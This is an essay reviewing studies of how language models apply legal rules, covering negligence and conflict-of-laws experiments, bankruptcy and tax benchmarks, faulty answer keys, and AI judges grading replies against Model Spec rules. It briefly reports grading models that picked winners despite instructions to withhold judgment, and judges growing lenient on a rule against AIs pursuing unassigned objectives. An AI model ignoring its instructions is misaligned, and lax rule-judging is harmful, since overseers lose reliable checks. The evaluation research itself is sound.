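Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, varied the facts of a negligence case. Some runs of a model were told that a precaution was common practice and others that it was rare, so a difference in verdicts had to come from that detail. Like people, certain models gave more weight to what others usually do than to whether the precaution was worth its cost, although textbooks stress cost. Across three studies with more than 10,000 simulated judgments, the models generally responded to the same factors as people but often weighted them differently, which can reverse the result in a close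 case.

### Sympathy, precedent and federal judges

Comparisons with professional judges come mainly from two experiments that researchers later repeated with models. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant facts that made the defendant more or less sympathetic. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and the facts about the defendant did not. Law students had behaved the same way, while the judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

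In the other experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) asked 61 federal judges whether Kansas or Nebraska law should govern a claim over a car accident. Some judges had to decide as a Wyoming court, which follows the rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. Others had to decide as a South Dakota court, which follows a standard that favors the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and no sign that sympathy did. The evidence that sympathy sways judges more than the law does therefore comes largely from the 32 judges in the war crimes case.

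Posner and Saran repeated the accident experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, reached the legally correct result in every case, and the federal judges did so in 52%. Choosing between the two states at random would be right 50% of the time, which is within the judges' margin of error of about 12 points either way for a sample of 61.

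According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner calls such models formalists, meaning that they follow the law strictly and disregard considerations such as fairness. The label suits GPT-4o in the war crimes case better than GPT-5 in the accident case. In a summary of their experiment, Spamann and Klerman (2023) noted that judges who were supposed to apply the flexible standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule instead. GPT-5 applied the standard as instructed, so it was less rigid than the judges on that point.

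A perfect score on one narrow question is also weak evidence of how a model would do on others. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, though they acknowledge that when the law is a standard, a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using discretion the standard allows. The experiment had also been public since 2022, so GPT-5 may have been trained on descriptions of it. The result still seriously challenges the assumption that human judges apply stated rules reliably.

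Criminal sentencing is harder to score because nobody knows the correct sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the judges' average as a benchmark, and every model came closer to it than the judges did. The study interprets this as greater accuracy. But individual judges' sentences vary around the group's average by definition, and a program that printed the average sentence for every offender would get a perfect score. The models were more consistent than the judges and close to the middle of judicial practice, but this doesn't show that they sentenced unusual offenders well.

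### Justice only on request

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested how people and language models decide cases in which law and fairness conflict. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the result. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide justly. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models' decisions. The models became somewhat less rigid when told to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would decide, but they stayed far more rigid than people.

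This seems to contradict Nunes and colleagues, whose models considered more than the wording. The results probably differ because the two studies tested different things. The purpose of a dog ban helps determine what the ban means, so someone can consider it while still applying the rule. Sympathy for a party usually lies outside the rule, and a model told to follow the law has some reason to leave it out. The instructions also differed, since Nunes and colleagues asked only whether someone had broken the rule and didn't tell the models which considerations to use.

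The rigidity that Katz and Zamir found thus comes partly from models following the prompt. Two people with the same dispute could get opposite answers because one asks what the law requires and the other asks what would be fair. Some rigidity remains without such a prompt, at least in GPT-4o. Katz's research page *AI and the Law* describes experiments on contracts in which one side suffers serious hardship. People sometimes gave up their rights or shared the loss, but GPT-4o almost never shared it and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct.

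### Strictness when nobody foresaw the case

Lawyers have long argued over whether judges should follow a statute's wording when it conflicts with the statute's purpose. Fixed rules make decisions predictable, but *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that discretion can produce fairer results in individual cases. The best argument for strictness is that people who depart from the wording will often do so by mistake.

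Suppose the wording gives a bad result in 5 of 100 ordinary cases. A strict judge makes 5 errors. A flexible judge who corrects all five, but wrongly departs from the wording in 10% of the other 95, makes about 10, so the strict judge does better. Now suppose the wording gives a bad result in half of 100 cases that the drafters did not foresee. The strict judge makes 50 errors, while the flexible judge, who still wrongly departs from the wording in 10% of the other 50, makes 5. The case for strictness is therefore weakest for new facts like the service dog, unless the judge can't tell them apart from ordinary ones.

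Neither of the experiments that Posner and Saran repeated tests a case in which a rule's wording and purpose disagree. In both, the law gave an answer and the sympathetic details were legally irrelevant, so it was correct to ignore those details. Posner suggests that strictness may still be a weakness, since law students share it, and asks whether anyone would want students as judges. This assumes that the judges' departures from the law reflect experience, which is hard to take for granted given their 52% in the accident case. Posner also has a reason that doesn't depend on the judges' accuracy, which is that he wants a human to decide any case that could go either way so that people can argue about the decision.

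Real criminal cases are closer to the problem, because the same charge can deserve very different outcomes. For *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had law professors and practising lawyers write three judgments for each case. One recorded what the court decided, another applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and the third relied on unsupported legal grounds. In 128 cases, the researchers then checked which judgment each model's outcome most resembled. All the commercial models listed here already have successors.

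| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

Tu and colleagues report that the commercial models err towards the statute's default outcome and the open-weight models towards unsupported grounds. The models' errors do follow this pattern, although for Gemini the difference is too small to be reliable. But the stronger, commercial models were no more rigid overall, since the open-weight models gave the default outcome at least as often. The commercial models rarely invented grounds, so rigidity made up a larger share of their few errors.

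GPT-5.6 matched the court's outcome far more often than expected of a strict formalist, which suggests that GPT-4o's rigidity is a poor guide to how later models behave. The comparable precedents in the prompts may have helped. The model may also have remembered the cases, which were public, since a well-known trial is recognizable even with the participants' names changed.

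## Long statutes with exceptions and cross-references

The service dog was hard to judge because the notice's writers had not foreseen it. With a long statute, a model can reach the wrong answer even when nothing in the case is doubtful, because it may be able to apply each provision but fail to combine them in a new case. Bankruptcy and tax law are well suited to testing this kind of novelty because a program can compute the correct answer.

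### Property that competes for the same exemption

Long problems are harder partly because small errors add up, as with CL-bench's long checklists. Provisions can also interact, so a choice that looks right for one piece of property is wrong for the case as a whole.

Suppose a homeowner in bankruptcy has used up the home exemption. The debtor also has a car worth $14,000 with $11,000 still owed on it, a motorcycle worth $4,500, a gold ring worth $900 and savings of $1,500. For this debtor, paragraph (d)(2) protects up to $5,025 in one vehicle, (d)(5) protects up to $1,675 in any property, and (d)(4) protects personal jewellery up to a limit higher than the ring's value.

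| Property | Debtor's interest | Exemptions that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Car | $3,000 | (d)(2), (d)(5) |
| Motorcycle | $4,500 | (d)(2), (d)(5) |
| Ring | $900 | (d)(4), (d)(5) |
| Savings | $1,500 | (d)(5) |

Each item would qualify for full protection if it were the debtor's only property. Together the four interests come to $9,900, of which the law can protect at most $7,075. The debtor does best by applying the vehicle exemption to the motorcycle, the jewellery exemption to the ring, and the $1,675 to the savings and a little of the car, which leaves $2,825 exposed.

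A model that applies the vehicle exemption to the car because the car is worth more fails to account for the loan and leaves $4,325 exposed. If it also applies $900 of the $1,675 to the ring, which has its own exemption, the exposed amount rises to $5,225. Every claim in that second plan is lawful, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the mistake.

### Thousands of generated bankruptcy cases

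*OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) tests models on problems like this, which a program generates and marks. Experts labelled more than 500 assets with every exemption that applies, and encoded the exemption laws of the federal government and five states. The program picks some assets and a history of house moves, describes them in sentences checked by a legal professional, and searches the lawful plans for one that leaves the least exposed to creditors. Testers can always generate cases that no model has seen, as they can with the invented statutes about rolangs.

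The published dataset has 9,765 samples across five tasks that follow the work of a debtor's lawyer. Depending on the task, the model must identify which jurisdictions' exemptions the debtor may use, which exemptions fit each asset, how much each exemption could protect, how much property must remain unprotected in total, or which complete set of exemption claims is best.

Even the first task takes several steps. In one sample, Luis Gonzalez moves to Pennsylvania in March 2020 and to Arizona in February 2024, then files for bankruptcy that July. Arizona's exemptions don't apply, because Gonzalez hasn't lived there for the whole 730 days before filing. The state that counts is instead the one where Gonzalez lived during the 180 days before those 730, which is Pennsylvania. The correct answer is therefore Pennsylvania's list of exemptions or the federal one.

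Servantez and colleagues tested 13 models, all since superseded. Their score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers that it gave. These are some of the scores for the full plan:

| Model | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.938 | 0.714 | 0.518 |
| o3 | 0.944 | 0.724 | 0.408 |
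| GPT-5 | 0.933 | 0.744 | 0.404 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.805 | 0.476 | 0.255 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.777 | 0.538 | 0.240 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.569 | 0.136 | 0.033 |

The basic cases involve a single debtor with two assets and two or three homes. The advanced ones involve a married couple with six to eight assets and five homes. They also include some distracting statements, and the prompt contains the laws of all five states. No model scored above 0.63 on any of the five tasks at the advanced level.

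The advanced cases are harder in several ways at once, so other parts of the benchmark change one thing at a time. When the number of assets rose from two to eight, Claude Sonnet 4's score for the full plan fell from 0.795 to 0.496, while its score for naming the exemptions that fit each asset fell only from 0.807 to 0.706. Servantez and colleagues attribute this kind of gap to competition between assets for the same allowances.

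Accumulated errors could explain most of the decline, though. A plan counts as correct only if it is lawful and protects as much as the best one, so each extra asset adds another chance of error. If the score is roughly the share of correct plans, and Claude's accuracy per asset stayed constant, 0.795 on two assets would imply about 0.40 on eight (0.795^4). Claude did better than that. GPT-4.1 fell from 0.611 to 0.182, which is also better than the 0.14 implied by the same calculation. GPT-5 barely declined, from 0.947 to 0.913. The weaker models failed often on large estates, but these figures don't show that competition between assets made each decision harder for them.

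Scores fell more sharply when the debtor had moved house. On the question of which exemptions a debtor may use, GPT-5 scored 1.00 with one home, 0.853 with three and 0.693 with four. Nine of the 13 models scored between 0.69 and 0.74 with four homes, although they differed widely on the other tasks. This similarity suggests a shared cause, which might be a common misreading of the 730-day rule or a fault in the answer key.

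The distracting statements are facts that look relevant but aren't. For example, one debtor's name is on a savings account of $8,150, but the money was an irrevocable gift to a 14-year-old nephew. With these distractions, o3's score for the full plan fell from 0.876 to 0.148 and GPT-5's from 0.844 to 0.529. Statements of opinion about the assets or the law lowered the scores less, to 0.765 for o3 and 0.742 for GPT-5.

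Servantez and colleagues conclude that models can discount irrelevant facts in simple tasks but have trouble doing so in complex ones. Yet o3's score for the total exposed amount, which also depends on leaving out the nephew's money and finding the best allocation, fell only from 0.868 to 0.764. So o3 probably solved most of the problems but made mistakes in writing out the plan, perhaps by listing property that didn't belong in it. That would still be a serious fault in a document that a debtor files with a court, but a different one from losing track of the law.

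### Tax, housing, immigration and baggage

*DEONTICBENCH* (Guangyao Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) covers more areas of law. Its 6,232 tasks concern federal income tax, state housing law, immigration appeals and airline baggage fees. The model receives the rules and the facts, then either answers directly or writes a program in the logic language Prolog. A solver, which is software that checks formally stated conditions, runs that program.

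The tax tasks come from SARA, the collection of hand-written cases on nine tax provisions that GPT-3 had partly seen. Some require calculating how much tax a person owes, and others require deciding whether a claim, such as "Alice's total exemption for 2015 is $4,000", follows from the statute and the facts.

Dou and colleagues report their main results on subsets of hard problems. On 35 tax amounts, o3 scored highest of the eight main models, with 44.4%. A coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, reached 45.8%. On 78 yes-or-no questions about housing, GPT-5.1 did best, with a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no") of 46.8 out of 100. Newer models have replaced all three. Dou and colleagues also report that frontier models gain 15% to 30% on the tax amounts when they can search the statute as a file.

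The low scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the problems. They had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two programs for every problem, and treated a problem as potentially hard if any of the six attempts failed. Reviewers then removed unclear cases by hand. Models will naturally do badly on problems that models have already failed. A wrong answer key also makes a problem look hard, so this method tends to select problems with wrong answer keys unless the reviewers catch them.

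The subsets are also small, so the 95% confidence interval around o3's 44.4% runs from about 29% to 60%. On housing, random guessing would score about 50% if "yes" and "no" were equally common, so even the best model may have done no better than chance.

Dou and colleagues took the hard problems that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt, and compared the models' programs with reference programs to find out what went wrong. The table shows the results when the models were given no worked examples. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

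| Type of problem | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Calculation | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | 35% | 52% | 13% | none |
| Tax claims | 47% | 42% | 12% | none |
| Housing | 93.5% | none | none | 6.5% |
| Immigration | 77.3% | none | none | 22.7% |
| Baggage fees | 12% | 6% | 75% | 7% |

On tax amounts, the models often found the right rule but recorded the wrong facts, such as a person's filing status or who counted as a dependant. On housing, they nearly always used the wrong provision or misread its conditions. Length can't be the main reason for the housing errors, because the statutes in the hard housing problems average only about 590 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), compared with about 6,100 in the tax problems. A short statute with an unclear condition may be harder to apply than a long one with precise definitions.

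### High scores on short tasks, low scores on whole cases

Models do far better on Guha and colleagues' *LegalBench*. In October 2026, the testing company Vals AI listed Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, and called the benchmark "largely saturated". Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

Older models also do well on Vals AI's list, so progress since DeonticBench and OpenExempt doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5 scores 86.0% and o3 scores 83.8%. Llama 4 Scout, which produced almost no correct plans for the advanced bankruptcy cases, scores 72.0%. Like the question about Alice's bike, many LegalBench tasks have a short rule, a few facts and one conclusion. The high scores are therefore good evidence that models can apply a short rule to a simple case, but little evidence of how well they apply long statutes.

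micro1's *LegalReasonBench* goes to the other extreme and has models work through whole legal matters. Practising lawyers wrote 50 of these, with case files, instructions and 2,236 marking criteria. Gemini 4 Argon met the weighted criteria best with 50.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 50.6%, and no model satisfied every criterion in any matter. The company has since tested newer models, but its analysis covers only the earlier ones.

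Every model scored higher on spotting legal issues than on stating or applying the rules. Gemini 4 Argon scored 74% on issues, 57% on rules and 58% on application, though for several other models the gaps were within the margin of error. Claude Fable 5.1 stated the governing rule correctly about four times in five when the case file contained the law, and about two times in five when it had to find the law itself.

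In one matter, models had all the relevant case law on a judge's refusal to give a jury instruction. Appeals courts usually defer to the trial judge on jury instructions, but this refusal called for review without deference. The models applied the usual standard anyway, much as they seem to fall back on the rule most jurisdictions follow.

micro1, which produced these results, sells expert-made data to AI developers, so low scores help advertise its product. Three language models did the marking, and they were unanimous on about 78% of the criteria. Using any one of them alone would have changed a model's average by no more than about six points, so the marking is reasonably stable, though the three may share errors. The gap in scores between cases where the model has the law and cases where it has to find it is probably more reliable than the exact scores.

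### Correct answers that benchmarks marked wrong

All of these scores depend on an answer key and a program that marks answers against it. Xiao and Cai (November 2026) checked nine benchmarks for rule-based decisions in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* and found faults in both the answer keys and the marking programs. They rescored unchanged answers from three recent models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the open-weight Gemma 4 31B.

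RuleArena, a 2025 benchmark, includes 300 tax returns. On one line of the tax form, the taxpayer must subtract credits from tax and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that computed the answer key left out the zero rule. In one return, the subtraction gives $7,102 − $8,192 = −$1,090. Entering zero leads to a final bill of $703, but the key carried the negative number forward and gave a refund of $387. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered $703, and the benchmark marked it wrong.

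Restoring the zero changed 27 of the 300 answers in the key. Haiku's score rose from 209 to 224, GPT-6 Luna's from 241 to 261 and Gemma's from 195 to 220. Of the 61 model answers that became correct, 48 had been marked wrong for explicitly applying an instruction on the form that the original key did not reflect.

The fault in LegalBench's tax-amount task was larger. The task accepts any answer within about 10% of the correct amount, but the marking program deleted decimal points before reading the number. It read a correct answer of $259,487.13 as $25,948,713 and rejected it. It would have accepted $2,594.87, because it would have read that as $259,487. It also rejected every answer when the correct amount was zero.

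| Model | Accepted by original program | Accepted after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8 of 96 | 91 of 96 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 of 96 | 88 of 96 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 of 96 | 87 of 96 |

Acceptance rose by more than 80 percentage points for each model, and GPT-6 Luna went from first place to last. A model that happened to answer in whole dollars would have avoided most of the earlier rejections, so older scores on this task may partly reflect whether a model writes cents. The effect on a LegalBench average should be small, because one task can move the average by at most 0.6 points if all 162 count equally.

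The corrected results also help interpret DeonticBench's 44.4%, because both benchmarks take their tax amounts from SARA. DeonticBench allows an error of only $1, reports on problems that models had failed, and tested older models. Each of these differences lowers the score, but nobody has measured by how much.

In one question from a second LegalBench task, Alice has a taxable income of $97,407, and the model must say whether she owes $24,056 under a particular subsection. The prompt includes the subsection's opening words but omits the tax rates. A model can verify the amount only if it remembers the rates, so a correct answer may show memory instead of rule application.

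### Faults in the newer benchmarks

Xiao and Cai also examined DeonticBench's reference programs for tax and immigration, and found faults in 20 of 618. In one tax case, Alice should get an exemption of $2,000 for herself and another for her father Bob. The program counts Bob twice and Alice not at all, which still gives the correct total of $4,000. The audit doesn't show that any final answer is wrong, so there is no reason yet to revise the models' scores. But training a model on these programs would teach it some incorrect law. The breakdown of errors is also less certain, because it relies on the same programs.

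In RuleArena's baggage problems, an airline may give a passenger a higher weight allowance for some bags, but the rules don't say which bags should get it. In one case, the total is $1,019 or $949 depending on the choice. The answer key uses the allocation that saves the most, although the instructions don't ask for it. DeonticBench took its baggage problems from RuleArena, and worked examples raised o3's score on them from 18.5% to 90.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 5.7% to 85.8%. The examples may have shown the models the unstated convention as well as helping them apply the rules.

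In OpenExempt, both spouses can sometimes claim the same exemption, but the program that calculates how much an exemption can protect counts only one claim. For one couple's $8,200 car, it gives a maximum of $4,450, while the benchmark's own final plan protects all $8,200. Xiao and Cai compared 100 records in this way and found such conflicts in 33.

The faulty amounts also affect the prompts, because some OpenExempt prompts give them to the model as steps already solved. Servantez and colleagues noticed that this help could lower scores. GPT-5's score for the total exposed amount fell from 0.650 to 0.557 when the prompt included the amounts, and they suggested that partial solutions disrupt a model's reasoning. The amounts were apparently too low in 55 of the 100 records for that task, so GPT-5 may have made errors by relying on them. Faulty amounts can't fully explain the drop, because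 the score also fell, to 0.588, when the prompt listed the exemptions that fit but no amounts.

Xiao and Cai tested the effect directly on 69 cases. To simplify the task, they stated that both spouses used the federal exemptions and specified which ones applied. They then asked for the smallest amount that had to stay exposed.

| Model | With the original amounts | With corrected amounts | With no amounts |
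|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 50 | 68 | 69 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 66 | 68 | 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 64 | 69 |

Without the supplied amounts, all three models solved every case. The correct answer was zero in 49 of them, but the models also got the other 20 right. Recent models can therefore allocate competing exemptions well once the applicable ones have been identified. The experiment left out the house moves, the choice between state and federal law, and the distracting statements, so it doesn't show that the models could now solve the advanced OpenExempt cases.

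### Which scores to recompute

Some faults affect only the marking, so researchers can rescore old answers. Others affect what the models read, which means running the tests again.

| Scores | What they need |
|---|---|
| RuleArena, tax | Rescoring, which can move a model by at most 9 points |
| LegalBench, tax amounts | Rescoring wherever the original marking program was used |
| LegalBench, tax claims | New runs for any prompt that lacks the necessary law |
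| RuleArena, baggage fees | New runs with a stated rule for allocating allowances |
| OpenExempt, amount each exemption can protect | A corrected key for married couples |
| OpenExempt, prompts with solved amounts | New runs with corrected amounts |

The OpenExempt fault doesn't affect the finding that weaker models fail more often as the number of assets grows, because every debtor in that experiment was single. It also doesn't affect the drop in performance with extra house moves, which involves no dollar amounts. The scores on advanced cases for how much each exemption can protect are unreliable, because all of those cases involve married couples. Xiao and Cai used language models to help with their review, had no legal experts, and chose which parts to examine closely. Other faults may therefore remain, and the number they found can't be used as an error rate for any benchmark.

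Even with perfect answer keys, these tests would cover only part of what makes a legal situation new. OpenExempt leaves out exemptions for property that is "reasonably necessary" and uses only assets that clearly either fit an exemption or don't, which excludes property like the electric cargo bicycle. SARA and RuleArena also have a single correct answer to each question. The tests cover new combinations of provisions, and a high score is little evidence of how a model would handle facts that no provision clearly covers.

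OpenExempt still includes one doubtful case, in which a debtor in Illinois owns a massage table for a licensed practice. The state's exemption law protects the tools of a person's trade, but a sentence at the end of the same section limits its exemptions to property for personal use. The answer key applies the tools exemption. Xiao and Cai leave the point unresolved because the tools exemption would protect almost nothing if that last sentence were read literally.

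## One rule judged alone and among other rules

The doubt about the Illinois massage table arises only when a reader reads the tools exemption together with the section's last sentence. A model could therefore answer differently depending on how much of the section is in the prompt, and both answers could be reasonable. But a model may also change its answer when the added provisions are irrelevant to the question.

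### When neighbouring provisions should matter

Courts interpret statutes using canons, which the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* describes as presumptions about how courts ordinarily read statutes. Under the whole-text canon, the text "must be construed as a whole" (Scalia and Garner, 2022).

*A Guide to Reading, Interpreting and Applying Statutes* (Clark and Connolly, 2026) gives an example from a federal identity theft law that punishes anyone who unlawfully "transfers, possesses, or uses" another person's means of identification. In ordinary English, someone who hands over a stolen card might be said to use it. But if "uses" covered every transfer, the word "transfers" would add nothing, so the neighbouring words are a reason to read "uses" more narrowly.

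Neighbouring provisions can even outweigh the most natural reading of a phrase. The Affordable Care Act offered tax credits for health insurance bought through "an Exchange established by the State", but the federal government ran the exchange in states that had not set one up. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed the credits on federal exchanges as well. It acknowledged that the phrase could exclude them, but reasoned that excluding them would undermine other parts of the Act and could destabilise insurance markets in those states. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that context is "not an excuse for rewriting" a law's terms.

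The Court named the provisions that changed its reading, so readers can check its reasoning and Scalia could attack each step. This matters because a lawyer can often find an opposite canon for any canon that supports an interpretation, as Clark and Connolly warn. If a model's verdict changes and its output doesn't identify which provision made the difference, the user can't check the reasoning.

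*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines a similar silence in models that grade other models' answers. Suppose one travel plan meets some of the grading criteria, another meets the rest, and the instructions don't give weights for the criteria. The first plan could win by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and lose by the same margin under another. A model that simply names a winner has chosen weights without disclosing it. A controlled test instructed models to withhold judgment when the criteria conflicted. In 577 cases, a model picked a winner anyway and kept to it when the order changed. In all of them, it picked the answer that met more criteria, although the instructions had ruled out deciding that way.

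### Fifty-seven rules for a chatbot

Liao and colleagues measured how much a model's verdict on a rule depends on the other rules in the prompt. They simplified OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave, into 57 short rules such as "Be warm" and "Don't provide information hazards". They collected 500 scenarios, each with a user's message and an AI's reply. Six judge models decided whether each reply broke the rules, both with all 57 rules in one prompt and with each rule in a separate call. The researchers made every call five times.

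The judges were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Olmo 3 32B and Muse Glimmer 30B. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.6 Luna, and none of the six is its developer's most capable model.

The formula for multi-rule inconsistency classifies a judge as inconsistent on a scenario if its verdict on the whole set of rules differs from the highest verdict it gives on any of the 57 rules alone.

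In one scenario, an exhausted parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old and wants a plain yes or no, without a lecture about consulting doctors. The AI replies that melatonin is generally considered safe, gives a dose, and adds that in the parent's place it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks. One rule forbids "regulated advice", such as medical advice that requires a licence. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only that rule, because the reply recommended a specific dose for a particular child, but found none when it was given all 57 rules.

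According to a summary of its reasoning, the model did consider the medical-advice question the second time, but treated the missing advice to see a doctor as a minor concern. It cited no other rule that would excuse the reply. In another scenario, a woman who feels "a bit buzzed" asks whether she should take over driving from her drunker husband, and the AI tells her to do so immediately. When GPT-OSS 120B was given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, it reasoned at length about drunk driving and found a violation. When given the full set of rules, it dismissed the issue in two short sentences.

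The share of replies found to break a rule differed significantly between the two settings for 37 to 45 of the 57 rules (64.9% to 78.9%), depending on the judge. Almost all of these shifts were towards leniency in the full set. The percentages count rules, not verdicts, so a rule is included even if the verdict changed for only a modest share of the 500 replies.

Many of the largest shifts involved style. Some of this leniency may be sensible, because the set asks for replies that are "thorough but efficient" and also "concise and conversational". Someone applying the whole set might excuse a long reply that would fail under the second rule alone. The formula doesn't account for this, because it treats a breach of any rule as a breach of the set.

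That defence is weaker for a rule that forbids an AI from pursuing objectives it wasn't given. All six judges were less likely to find a violation of that rule when they judged it within the full set than when they judged it alone. But at least one judge was significantly stricter about "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm" when it appeared among the other rules.

The difference arose when the judges assessed individual rules, not when they combined their verdicts. In the main test, they had to record a verdict on each of the 57 rules before giving an overall one, and the overall verdict almost always matched the recorded ones.

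### How much of the growth is arithmetic

Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios when given two randomly chosen rules, and on 40% to 80% when given all 57. Inconsistency could grow with the number of rules even if no rule affected the reading of any other, so this increase does not by itself show that the presence of many rules distorts judgment.

Suppose a reply breaks no rule, and a judge correctly finds no violation when given the whole set of rules. When given one rule at a time, it wrongly finds a violation 1% of the time, independently for each rule. A single false violation makes the two results conflict, because the formula takes the highest verdict. The chance of at least one is about 2% with two rules (1 − 0.99²) and about 44% with 57 (1 − 0.99⁵⁷). With a 5% error rate, inconsistency would rise from about 10% to about 95%, more growth than any of the judges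 showed. Real errors aren't independent, so these figures don't predict the results, but they show that growth in inconsistency alone is poor evidence of interaction between rules.

Liao and colleagues tested whether random variation between calls could explain the growth. They replaced each set of five verdicts with the majority verdict, and the inconsistency rates barely changed. Majority voting would remove almost all random false reports. If each call has a 1% chance of a false report, the chance of false reports in at least three of five calls is about 0.001% for a single rule and 0.06% across all 57.

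The test doesn't remove errors that a judge repeats. A judge that reads "Be creative" as requiring originality in every reply will flag a plain answer about train times in all five calls. These errors can still accumulate as the number of rules grows.

The rule-by-rule comparison avoids this problem. It compares verdicts on "Be warm" alone and in the full set, for the same 500 replies. An error that a judge makes in both settings cancels out, and no errors accumulate across rules. The 44% calculation can't explain why judges found fewer violations of the same rule when it appeared with other rules.

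This comparison still doesn't show which verdict is right. Seeing only one rule may lead a judge to suspect that the reply broke it, in which case the more lenient verdict, given with the full set, could be the better one. The comparison also doesn't show that the other rules changed how the judge interpreted the rule. Gemma 4 31B's reasoning about the full set averaged about 1,600 tokens, or roughly 28 per rule, so the model may have examined each rule less closely.

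*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports related effects in older models that graded answers against checklists. On medical conversations, Qwen3 32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria whether it saw them singly or together. All the verdicts on a conversation matched only 36% of the time, mostly because each additional criterion is another chance for a mismatch. With ten criteria and independent changes in verdict, all ten would match about 30% of the time (0.887¹⁰).

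The average change per criterion is better evidence because it doesn't accumulate as criteria are added. On scientific questions, scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3 32B's scores moved by an average of 0.203 points when it saw two criteria together and 0.362 when it saw eight. When criteria from unrelated conversations were added, all of its original scores stayed the same in only 20% of cases, although the added criteria could not properly affect the meaning of the original ones. The models' scores agreed across repeated runs at least 98% of the time, so random variation explains little of this.

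Checklist scores didn't always become more lenient. When Qwen3 14B saw the criteria together, it raised one business ethics answer's comprehension score from 3 to 4 out of 5 but lowered the answer's factuality score from 3 to 2. The leniency that Liao and colleagues found may therefore depend on the kind of rule or the question, and may not be a general effect of longer prompts.

### Prompts, training and rewritten rules

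An obvious remedy is to tell the judge to consider every rule. Liao and colleagues compared three prompts. The first asked a plain question about the whole set of rules, the second encouraged the judge to go through them one by one, and the third required it to write a verdict on each. The table gives the share of scenarios on which each judge was inconsistent.

| Judge model | Plain question | Encouraged to check each rule | Required to record each verdict |
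|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |

Requiring written verdicts helped three judges and made two worse, and Liao and colleagues conclude that prompting is not a reliable fix. The milder prompt significantly reduced inconsistency for three judges and didn't significantly increase it for any, which is better than their conclusion suggests. But even in the best result in the table, a judge was still inconsistent on 38% of scenarios.

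Telling the judges which rules take priority also had mixed effects. When the researchers restored the Model Spec's ranking of its rules, inconsistency fell for three judges, rose for two and didn't change significantly for Olmo. They then counted only missed violations of the 20 highest-ranking rules, along with violations that no single-rule verdict supported. No other instruction can override those 20 rules, so a proper reading of the whole set hardly justifies missing a violation of one. Every judge was still inconsistent on at least 20% of scenarios. False reports could account for much of that minimum, however, since an error rate of 1% on each of 20 rules produces at least one false report in about 18% of cases.

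Training had a larger effect. The researchers rewarded Gemma 4 31B when its verdict on the whole set of rules matched the one implied by its original verdicts on single rules. On scenarios outside the training data, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The model changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of those on single rules, and its reasoning about the whole set grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens.

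Whether this made Gemma a better judge depends on whether its original single-rule verdicts were right. If some of them reported violations that weren't there, training taught the model to repeat those errors. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that it would be equally valid to train in the other direction, towards the verdicts on the whole set. They also trained the much smaller Qwen3 8B, which became more consistent but ended up finding a violation in almost every reply, and a model that nearly always gives the same verdict is consistent even if it judges badly.

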